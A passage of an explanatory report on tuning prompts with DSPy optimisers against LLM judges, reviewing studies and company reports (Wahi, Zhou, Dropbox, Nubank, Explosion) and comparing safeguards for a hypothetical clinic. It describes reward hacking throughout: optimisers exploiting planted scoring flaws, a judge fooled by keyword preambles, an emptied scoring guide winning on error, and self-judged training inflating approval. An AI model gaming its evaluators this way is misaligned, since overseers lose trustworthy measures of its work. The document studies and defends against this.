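For the last row, the editing model received only a general description of what to remove, namely anything that exploited a loophole in the scoring. It kept instructions such as "Do NOT include critique", which look harmless to someone who doesn't know that the user asked for a critique. In the other two tasks, the general description worked about as well as the specific one. Whoever edits the clinic's prompt should therefore know what doctors need from a summary, because "Include any advice from relatives" looks sensible to someone who doesn't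 know that a doctor may have forty letters to read before lunch.

Sometimes the edited prompt still caused part of the problem. An instruction to use jargon such as "quantum" and "surveillance" was enough to make the model support users' delusions with pseudoscience. The clinic should therefore check new summaries after editing the prompt, even if every remaining line looks harmless.

Demonstrations also need checking, because an example of the unwanted behaviour can encourage it without describing it. This matters more for BootstrapFewShot and MIPROv2 than for GEPA.

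Someone reading the tuned prompt can also miss a fault that the model had from the start. In an early version of the word chains, the user only asked the model to assess each phrase "with a ruthlessly critical eye". The model rarely criticised itself whatever the prompt, so GEPA's prompt didn't have to mention self-criticism. Biddulph's *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, a blog post about an earlier version of the paper, suggests that a test of whether a score encourages some behaviour may have to start with a model that doesn't already show it. If the clinic's model tends to be wordy, a judge that rewards length could favour its summaries even if the tuned prompt doesn't mention length.

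### How much the result depends on the set-up

LLM judges did most of the measuring, so Biddulph and Carroll had two people check some of it. Each person labelled 120 items. For some items, they judged whether a prompt or a model's written reasoning described the exploit, and for the others, whether an answer used it. The LLM judges agreed with the people on 88% of labels, while the two people agreed with each other on 93%.

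That is good overall, but the judges did worse at identifying whether an answer had exploited the flaw, which bears most directly on the rewards. They matched the human labels in 48 of 60 of these comparisons, or 80%. The check also didn't cover GPT-5-mini's ratings of the links in the word chains or of the five qualities, which determine the true reward in the flattery task. Even if the ratings of the five qualities were accurate, the researchers say that maximising those qualities would be undesirable in practice, since it would mean always telling people to talk to another human. Only the misleading hints task has a true reward that needs no judge, and it has the crudest flaw. People didn't say which answers they preferred in any of the tasks.

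The planted flaws were also easier to find than usual, because three of the four versions of GEPA included a request to look for exploits. All the prompts in the table of highest rewards came from these versions. Biddulph and Carroll added the request because the models writing the prompts seemed reluctant to suggest cheating.

Without the request, GEPA still readily exploited the misleading hints, and its final proxy reward was only 0.06 lower on average. In each of the other two tasks, just one of nine runs produced prompts that led the model to exploit the flaw more than 60% of the time. An ordinary GEPA run may therefore find an obvious flaw quickly but miss a subtler one. However, GEPA received only scores in these runs, and written feedback can reveal a judge's criteria much sooner.

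### Training a model against its own judgement

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studied a naturally occurring flaw, which is that a judge without the correct answer may accept a wrong one that looks right. The experiment changed the model's weights and not only its prompt, so it isn't a test of DSPy. But it uses the same design, with accuracy against the correct answers as the second score.

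The main experiment used Qwen3-4B and school-level maths problems:

1. The model wrote four answers to each question, with its usual step-by-step reasoning switched off.
2. The same model judged each answer without seeing the correct one.
3. Training made the model more likely to write answers like those it had accepted and less likely to write answers like those it had rejected.
4. Zhou compared the judge's verdicts with the correct answers on 1,319 other questions.

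The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers fell from 21% to 20%. In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded the model for matching the correct answer instead. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points and the gap between approval and accuracy hardly changed, so training alone doesn't explain the inflated scores.

The judge was already far too lenient before training, and a short calculation shows how much worse it could get. Let *a* be the share of answers that are correct, *t* the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Its approval rate is *at* + (1 − *a*)*f*, so the gap between approval and accuracy is

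$$\text{gap}=(1-a)f-a(1-t)\le 1-a$$

With only 20% of answers correct, the gap can reach 80 points, and training brought it to about 74. When the model could reason before answering, its accuracy before training was 84%, so the gap could reach only 16 points, and it was about 9. A judge of this kind therefore does the most damage where outputs are often wrong. If the clinic's summaries are nearly all accurate, a judge that misses errors can do little harm. But this limit applies only to correctness, not to length or style.

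Adding more judges didn't solve the problem. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 48% of the wrong answers before training and 57% after, while Gemma 3 12B accepted 76% before and 92% after. When these two and the original judge all had to approve an answer, the share of wrong answers that passed still rose from 44% to 55%. But when Zhou trained Gemma 3 12B in the same way, approval rose clearly in three of five runs and not at all in the other two.

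Zhou also tested selection without training, which is closer to what DSPy does. A small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and selection relied on its own verdicts. Compared with taking one program at random, choosing from 16 raised the share that worked only from 27% to 29%, but widened the gap between the model's approval rate and the success rate from 20 to 59 percentage points.

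*Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (Alazraki, Tan and colleagues, 2025) showed that researchers can train a model to write text that raises judges' scores when the text is placed before a task.

Zhou's remedy is to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the one being judged. On 128 maths questions, a judge instructed to work out the answer for itself still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its answer first, it accepted 1.2%. In a stricter version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the other answer. This version accepted none of about 380 wrong answers when it was used as the reward for training.

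The remedy works only if the judge can do the task. On the coding problems, it narrowed an 8-billion-parameter judge's gap from 38 to 23 points but widened the smallest judge's from 59 to 64. It also requires a final answer that can be matched exactly, which a summary doesn't have. The clinic could try something similar by having its judge list the drug, the procedure and the patient's questions before it is given the summary. Zhou leaves open-ended tasks to future work, so the clinic would have to test this against doctors' verdicts. The list might help the judge catch a missing question about timing, but it wouldn't show whether doctors want the sister mentioned.

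### Flaws that nobody planted

Most DSPy users don't know where their metric is wrong and wouldn't ask the optimiser to exploit it. Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), in *PrefPO*, looked for gaming under these more ordinary conditions. They used 148 requests with strict rules, such as a minimum number of sentences, that GPT-4o sometimes broke. Optimisers rewrote each request to make GPT-4o follow its rules more reliably. An LLM judge then flagged 86% of the prompts from TextGrad and 37% of those from PrefPO, the researchers' own optimiser, for gaming the rules.

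The judge also flagged 12.8% of the original requests, and nobody checked its verdicts against people's. The difference between the two optimisers is therefore more informative than either optimiser's percentage. Singhal and colleagues didn't test GEPA or MIPROv2 because those look for one prompt that suits many inputs, and the experiment needed a separate prompt for each request.

The gaming was also milder than in the planted experiments. In one example, a request for at least 50 sentences became one for exactly 65, which still meets the original requirement but gives the user a longer text than necessary. The clinic's 15-word limit could similarly shrink to 10, leaving no room for "and for how long?". Telling PrefPO to make only minimal changes reduced the flagged share to 31%, but the share of requests that passed in all 20 trials also fell, from 82% to 76%.

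*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a more serious case from a production system, in which an optimiser exploited a judge's bias towards certain words. An optimiser can therefore find a flaw that nobody planted or pointed out. We don't know how often this happens with DSPy, because the experiments with planted flaws made those flaws unusually rewarding to exploit, and *PrefPO* tested other optimisers.

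The clinic can still use the two-score design to investigate a flaw it only suspects. If it thinks its judge favours longer summaries, it could tune the prompt twice with the same letters and budget, once to the judge's usual score and once to that score with points deducted for extra words. Doctors would then compare the two sets of summaries without knowing which was which. If they clearly preferred the summaries from the prompt tuned with the deduction, the clinic would have good evidence that the judge's bias towards longer summaries was making the results worse.

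A better experiment would repeat each tuning several times, as a commenter on Biddulph's post suggests, to show how far the results converge. An instruction that appears in most of the tuned prompts probably reflects something the metric rewards, while one that appears only once may be due to chance in the search.

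## Reports from companies that tune prompts with LLM judges

Companies that tune prompts for their own products run into problems that laboratory experiments leave out, such as software that parses an output incorrectly or a database with wrong labels. Their reports can show that a failure or a repair happened in real use, but not how often, because companies choose what to publish. GEPA's *Showcase*, a web page listing dozens of uses of the optimiser, includes an invitation to send in a "success story", so most failures will never appear there. Few reports have a proper control either, so if a company changes its prompt, model and tools in the same month, nobody can tell which change its users liked.

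*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* gives the most detailed account of failures, covering several months of automatic prompt tuning for reviewing contracts and computer code. Wahi built the optimiser independently of DSPy, but it worked similarly. A language model proposed changes to a prompt, and the software kept each change that didn't lower the score.

### A judge that rewarded certain words

In one group of tasks, a program had to decide whether a contract clause broke a policy, quote the offending words and explain the problem. Human reviewers had already done the same. The software compared the program's decision and quotation directly with the reviewers', and an LLM judge decided whether the two explanations matched.

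The judge was too strict about wording. It once rejected an explanation because a standard phrase was missing, although the program and the reviewer had objected to the same clause for compatible reasons. The optimiser found an easy way to satisfy it:

1. The judge tended to accept explanations that contained certain policy terms.
2. The optimiser added an instruction to begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of those terms.
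3. The share of explanations that the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%.
4. The program's precision in finding faulty clauses didn't change.

A lawyer would have received equally accurate findings with more boilerplate, even though the program seemed to reason far better from the judge's score alone. The clinic would have the same problem if its judge favoured the phrase "clinically relevant" and the tuned prompt made every summary start with it.

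The exact size of the jump is uncertain. These tasks had between 9 and 19 cases each, and no single number in that range can produce both percentages, so the judge probably assessed a different number of explanations before and after the change. Wahi also reports no comparison of the two sets of explanations by human readers. The result therefore shows that the score rose without better detection, but not that people preferred the old prompt.

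### An empty scoring guide with a better score

The other failure happened while Wahi was tuning a judge that rated collections of code from 1 to 5 on qualities such as robustness. The judge's own score was its mean absolute error, the average distance between its ratings and the reference ratings, so a lower score was better.

1. The model that rewrote the judge's prompt replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder, "[...Core Rubrics...]".
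2. With no guide to follow, the judge wrote loose prose that didn't contain the expected ratings.
3. The software couldn't find any ratings, so it silently entered a 3 for every quality.
4. The original judge had given many 4s and 5s, and a constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings on average. The error fell from 0.96 to 0.92.
5. The software selected the broken prompt as the winner, and only a human check uncovered the mistake.

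A judge can lower its average error by giving every program the same rating. Suppose the correct ratings for four programs are 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a judge gives them 3, 4, 4 and 5. Its average error is 1, although it puts the programs in the right order. Giving every program a 3 would halve the error but make it impossible to tell the best program from the worst.

### Six rounds of tuning a judge

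Wahi also tried to bring the code judge closer to the reference ratings by revising its prompt in six rounds. Each version rated the same 54 collections of code:

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches out of 54 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original scoring guide | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions, to make the judge less lenient | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | A limit on the score of code with one kind of memory leak | 25 | 0.69 |
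| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | A limit on the score of code with another kind of leak | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Rounds 2 to 5 made no real difference. In round 6, Wahi changed only the order of the output, not the scoring guide. A language model writes from beginning to end, so a judge's score can depend on its explanation only if the explanation comes first. DSPy's ChainOfThought module already uses this order.

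The change is sensible and takes little effort, but the evidence for it is weak. Round 6 produced only three more matches than the original prompt, and Wahi ran each version once. The conclusion that rewording a judge's instructions achieves little may not hold elsewhere, since Sarmah and colleagues gained about 5 points by tuning a judge with MIPROv2.

The reference ratings are also a problem, because senior engineers rated only 15 of the 54 collections and a model tuned to imitate them rated the other 39. The table therefore mostly shows how well one model agreed with another. The final prompt matched 80% of the reference ratings on a subset of 15 collections, but 52% on all 54. If those 15 were the ones the engineers had rated, the judge matched 12 of the engineers' 15 ratings and only 16 of the model's 39. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, but the change from human to model-made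 ratings could explain part of it.

The report has other limits, most of which Wahi acknowledges. Wahi is the sole author and also designed the recommended system of safeguards. Every model came from one family, and most of the test suites had fewer than 20 cases. Wahi recorded failures as they came up and warns that the list does not show how common each one is.

### Dropbox's relevance judge

Dropbox started with more human ratings and got better results. Dropbox says its judge rates from 1 to 5 how well a document answers a search query in Dash, the company's workplace search tool. Human annotators rated the same query-document pairs and explained their ratings. Dropbox then used DSPy to tune the judge to bring its ratings closer to theirs.

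The measure was normalised mean squared error, which runs from 0 for perfect agreement to 100. The largest possible gap between two ratings is 4 points, or 16 when squared, as Meyerzon (2026), in *Using LLMs to amplify human labeling and improve Dash search relevance*, explains. The natural way to get a scale from 0 to 100 is therefore

$$\text{error}=\frac{100}{16}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(j_i-h_i)^2$$

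where *j* is the judge's rating of a document, *h* is the human rating and *n* is the number of documents. If annotators give three documents 5, 3 and 2 and the judge gives them 4, 3 and 4, the squared gaps are 1, 0 and 4. Their average is 1.67, so the error is 10.4. A single mistake of two points counts as much as four mistakes of one point.

GEPA reduced the error from 8.83 to 4.86 for gpt-oss-120b, an open model that costs much less to run than OpenAI's o3, which Dropbox had been using. By the formula above, the typical gap (the square root of the average squared gap) fell from about 1.2 points to 0.9. Dropbox had written the original prompt for o3, so part of the gain came from adapting the prompt to a new model. The engineers thought they could eventually have done this by hand, but they estimate that DSPy cut the work from one or two weeks to one or two days.

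Clemm (2026), in *Engineering VP Josh Clemm on how we use knowledge graphs*, points out that people also disagree about relevance, so an error of zero may be impossible. Dropbox doesn't report the annotators' error against each other, so it is hard to say whether the judge's error of 4.86 is already as low as a person's or how much it could improve.

GEPA's written feedback on each disagreement included the gap, the annotator's explanation and the judge's explanation. It also included a reminder to write general rules, leave out details of particular examples and keep the 1-to-5 scale.

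Dropbox had a reason for each part of the reminder. In early trials, the optimiser copied keywords, usernames and whole phrases from the examples into the prompt, which helped only on those examples. Some candidate prompts also changed the scale to 1–3 or 1–4. A narrower scale prevents some of the largest errors, such as giving a worthless document a 5, so it may have lowered the error for much the same reason as Wahi's constant 3.

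Dropbox guards against one of Wahi's failures by counting any output that its software can't read as completely wrong, but this rule can make it hard to see what tuning has improved. With gemma-3-12b, a much smaller model, tuning cut the number of unreadable outputs from 358 of 856 to 9, and the error fell from 46.88 to 17.26. If each unreadable output counted as an error of 100, those 358 account for about 42 of the original 46.88 points, and the readable ratings would have had an average error of about 9 before tuning and 16 after it. This comparison isn't exact, because the outputs that were readable from the start may have concerned easier documents. Tuning clearly repaired the format, but it may not have improved the ratings. Dropbox used MIPROv2 for this experiment, although GEPA's showcase credits GEPA.

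The o3 judge was already in use across several systems, so Dropbox let DSPy change much less of its prompt. People explained the judge's mistakes, and the team turned their explanations into one-line rules, for instance that a document over a year old should usually lose at least a point. DSPy could only choose which rules to include and how to combine them.

### From tuned judges to a chat assistant

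Dropbox later tuned the prompt of Dash's chat assistant, whose answers people read directly. *How we used DSPy to turn AI evaluations into better responses* (Jumani and Meyerzon, 2026) describes two stages. Human evaluators first reviewed a small set of the company's own chats on five points, including whether the assistant had understood the request and chosen the right sources. They gave scores, wrote notes and recorded the type of any failure. DSPy used these reviews to tune the LLM judges.

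In the second stage, GEPA tuned the assistant's prompt to the judges' scores. It ran each candidate prompt on past chats and used the judges' reasoning as feedback for the next version. Compared with the previous prompt, the winning prompt reduced incomplete answers by 26% and answers that missed a key part of the request by 13%. The company saw the improvement within a day of launch. Answers also became 9.8% shorter on average, which suggests the judges weren't simply rewarding length.

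Jumani and Meyerzon present this as a benefit to users, but report no blind comparison of old and new answers and no user ratings. They also don't say who identified the incomplete answers after launch. It was probably the judges, in which case the same judges guided the tuning and measured its success. The percentages are also relative, so a 26% reduction could mean a fall from 40% of answers to about 30%, or from 4% to 3%. Users would be far more likely to notice the first.

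Nubank, a bank with over 100 million customers, collected customers' opinions. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, used GEPA to tune judges that checked a support assistant's conversations about undelivered bank cards. Three analysts labelled each example, with disagreements settled by majority vote. On examples not used for tuning, four judges were 3 to 20 points more accurate than with a short hand-written prompt.

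The bank then used the judges to discard weak versions of the assistant and tested the rest with real customers. Versions that failed fewer of the judges' checks generally got better ratings. The best ones reduced the failure rate by 20 to 25 percentage points and raised a satisfaction score, based on how likely customers were to recommend the service, by 37 points.

This is good evidence that tuned judges can predict what customers think, at least when the versions differ a lot, but it doesn't show that customers prefer tuned prompts, because GEPA tuned only the judges. People revised the assistant's prompt by hand, and later versions also had new tools for looking up deliveries and ordering replacement cards. When the bank switched the assistant from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, it did worse on the check for concise answers but better with customers, which shows why no single check should be used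 to choose between versions.

### Clinical summaries with a high similarity score

Explosion tuned a program that summarises clinical case reports. Before tuning, its summaries had a BERTScore of 87.19 out of 100, which suggests they were close in meaning to the human-written references. One person then read 30 of them and found that they often left out clinically important details.

The reviewer marked each summary for accuracy, completeness and conciseness, and combined the marks into a single score. This score had a correlation of 0.14 with BERTScore, 0.12 with a version of BERTScore that also counted shared medical terms, and 0.28 with an LLM judge's score. But with only 30 summaries, a correlation of 0.28 is compatible with anything from about −0.1 to 0.6, so the judge may not have been better than BERTScore.

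The reviewer's score also gave completeness a weight of 50% and accuracy 30%, while the judge's instructions reversed the two. Suppose one summary is accurate and concise but incomplete, and another is complete and concise but contains a major error. The reviewer's score would be 0.5 for the first and 0.7 for the second, whereas a judge that followed its instructions perfectly would give them 0.7 and 0.5. Most doctors would probably prefer the judge's ranking, but an optimiser guided by it would pursue a different goal from the one the reviewer had set.

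The optimiser also received the reviewer's comments, but in a less useful form than Dropbox's feedback. Dropbox's software wrote new feedback for every output, while Explosion's code attached the reviewer's original comment to each case report and sent it again whatever the new summary contained. If the comment was "leaves out the diagnosis", the optimiser would keep receiving it even after the summaries included the diagnosis, and might keep adding instructions about it.

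Explosion treats the 14-point rise in the judge's score after tuning as a substantial improvement in quality. That may be right, but the reviewer didn't rate the new summaries. Explosion also sells Prodigy, the annotation software used in the example, so it has a commercial interest in showing that human feedback improves tuning.

### Comparing the safeguards

Each of the four main safeguards can catch some of these failures and miss others:

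| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels in the metric | A judge whose scores differ from people's | Wrong labels, and qualities that nobody labelled |
| Held-out cases | A prompt that works only on the tuning examples | An error that the judge makes on new cases too |
| Reading the tuned prompt | Copied examples, stock phrases, an empty scoring guide | Harmless-looking instructions with bad effects |
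| Blind comparison with the untuned prompt | A higher score without better outputs | Rare mistakes, and faults that readers overlook |

Human labels only help the optimiser if they are recorded correctly. In another of Wahi's cases, faulty software recorded some clauses as acceptable when reviewers had objected to them. The program correctly reported that one agreement lacked compulsory tax clauses, but the incorrect label made its answer look wrong. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the prompt. A person could have found the mistake before tuning by reviewing the cases where the program and the labels disagreed.

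Held-out cases are the standard protection against overfitting. In *Optimizing GEPA for production*, Wang (2026) of Decagon, which sells AI agents for customer service, used them to show that more data can make a tuned prompt worse. When GEPA had 500 examples instead of 50, the prompt for a classification task grew 75% longer and did 2% worse on held-out conversations. A length limit made the prompts about four times shorter and reduced performance by only 0.8%. But a held-out set can be too small to be much use. In Wahi's largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the tuning cases and by 10.5 on the held-out ones, but the held-out gain was only two cases out of 19.

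Companies can also use held-out cases to check requirements that the metric ignores. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, tuned prompts with GEPA, MIPROv2 and another optimiser to answer questions correctly. The prompts also asked for citations and a fixed output format, which the metric didn't score. On one benchmark, accuracy rose from 19% to between 41% and 54%, but many outputs no longer contained citations. The tuned prompts had led the model to reason at length first, so it often reached the 200-token limit before answering. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens restored the missing answers and citations and increased accuracy further.

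Han and Kim also tested a simple safeguard that rejected any prompt with a net increase in broken requirements. On that benchmark it rejected every tuned prompt, so the whole gain in accuracy was lost. In three runs even the original prompt failed when retested, because one or two answers had changed. The clinic should allow for some random variation and find out why a prompt breaks a requirement before discarding it.

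Reading the prompt takes minutes and would have exposed both the empty scoring guide and the preamble full of policy terms. It would have helped Han and Kim less, because their tuned prompts still contained the key phrase of almost every requirement that the outputs broke. Wahi had a language model review each proposed change, and it approved six that then lowered the score. One cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Anyone who reads a tuned prompt should therefore also read some of its outputs.

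It takes a blind comparison to establish which outputs people prefer, because none of these three checks does so. A first comparison can be small. For *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025), ten graduate students compared outputs from two optimisers' prompts on 20 examples, in random order. On average, 87% of them chose the output that the judge had scored higher. This tested the judge on pairs that it had already scored differently, and it didn't include an untuned prompt. The clinic would need to pick letters at random and include its original prompt. To detect a slight preference, it would need several hundred pairs.

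A company can test whether a text is useful when that matters more than whether readers like it. Spotify used DSPy to tune a prompt that describes listeners' tastes for its recommendation systems. The tuned prompt scored well with LLM judges and was a third as long as the best hand-written one, but Fazelnia, Gigioli and colleagues (2026), in *Textual User Taste*, treat such scores only as a diagnostic. In another test, a language model predicted which of five tracks a listener would play later. It did better with that listener's description than with none, and worse with another listener's.

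The clinic should do the blind comparison last because it takes the most of the doctors' time. Reading the tuned prompt and scoring it on unused letters would take less than a day, and if the prompt fails either check, there is no point in asking eight doctors to compare its summaries.
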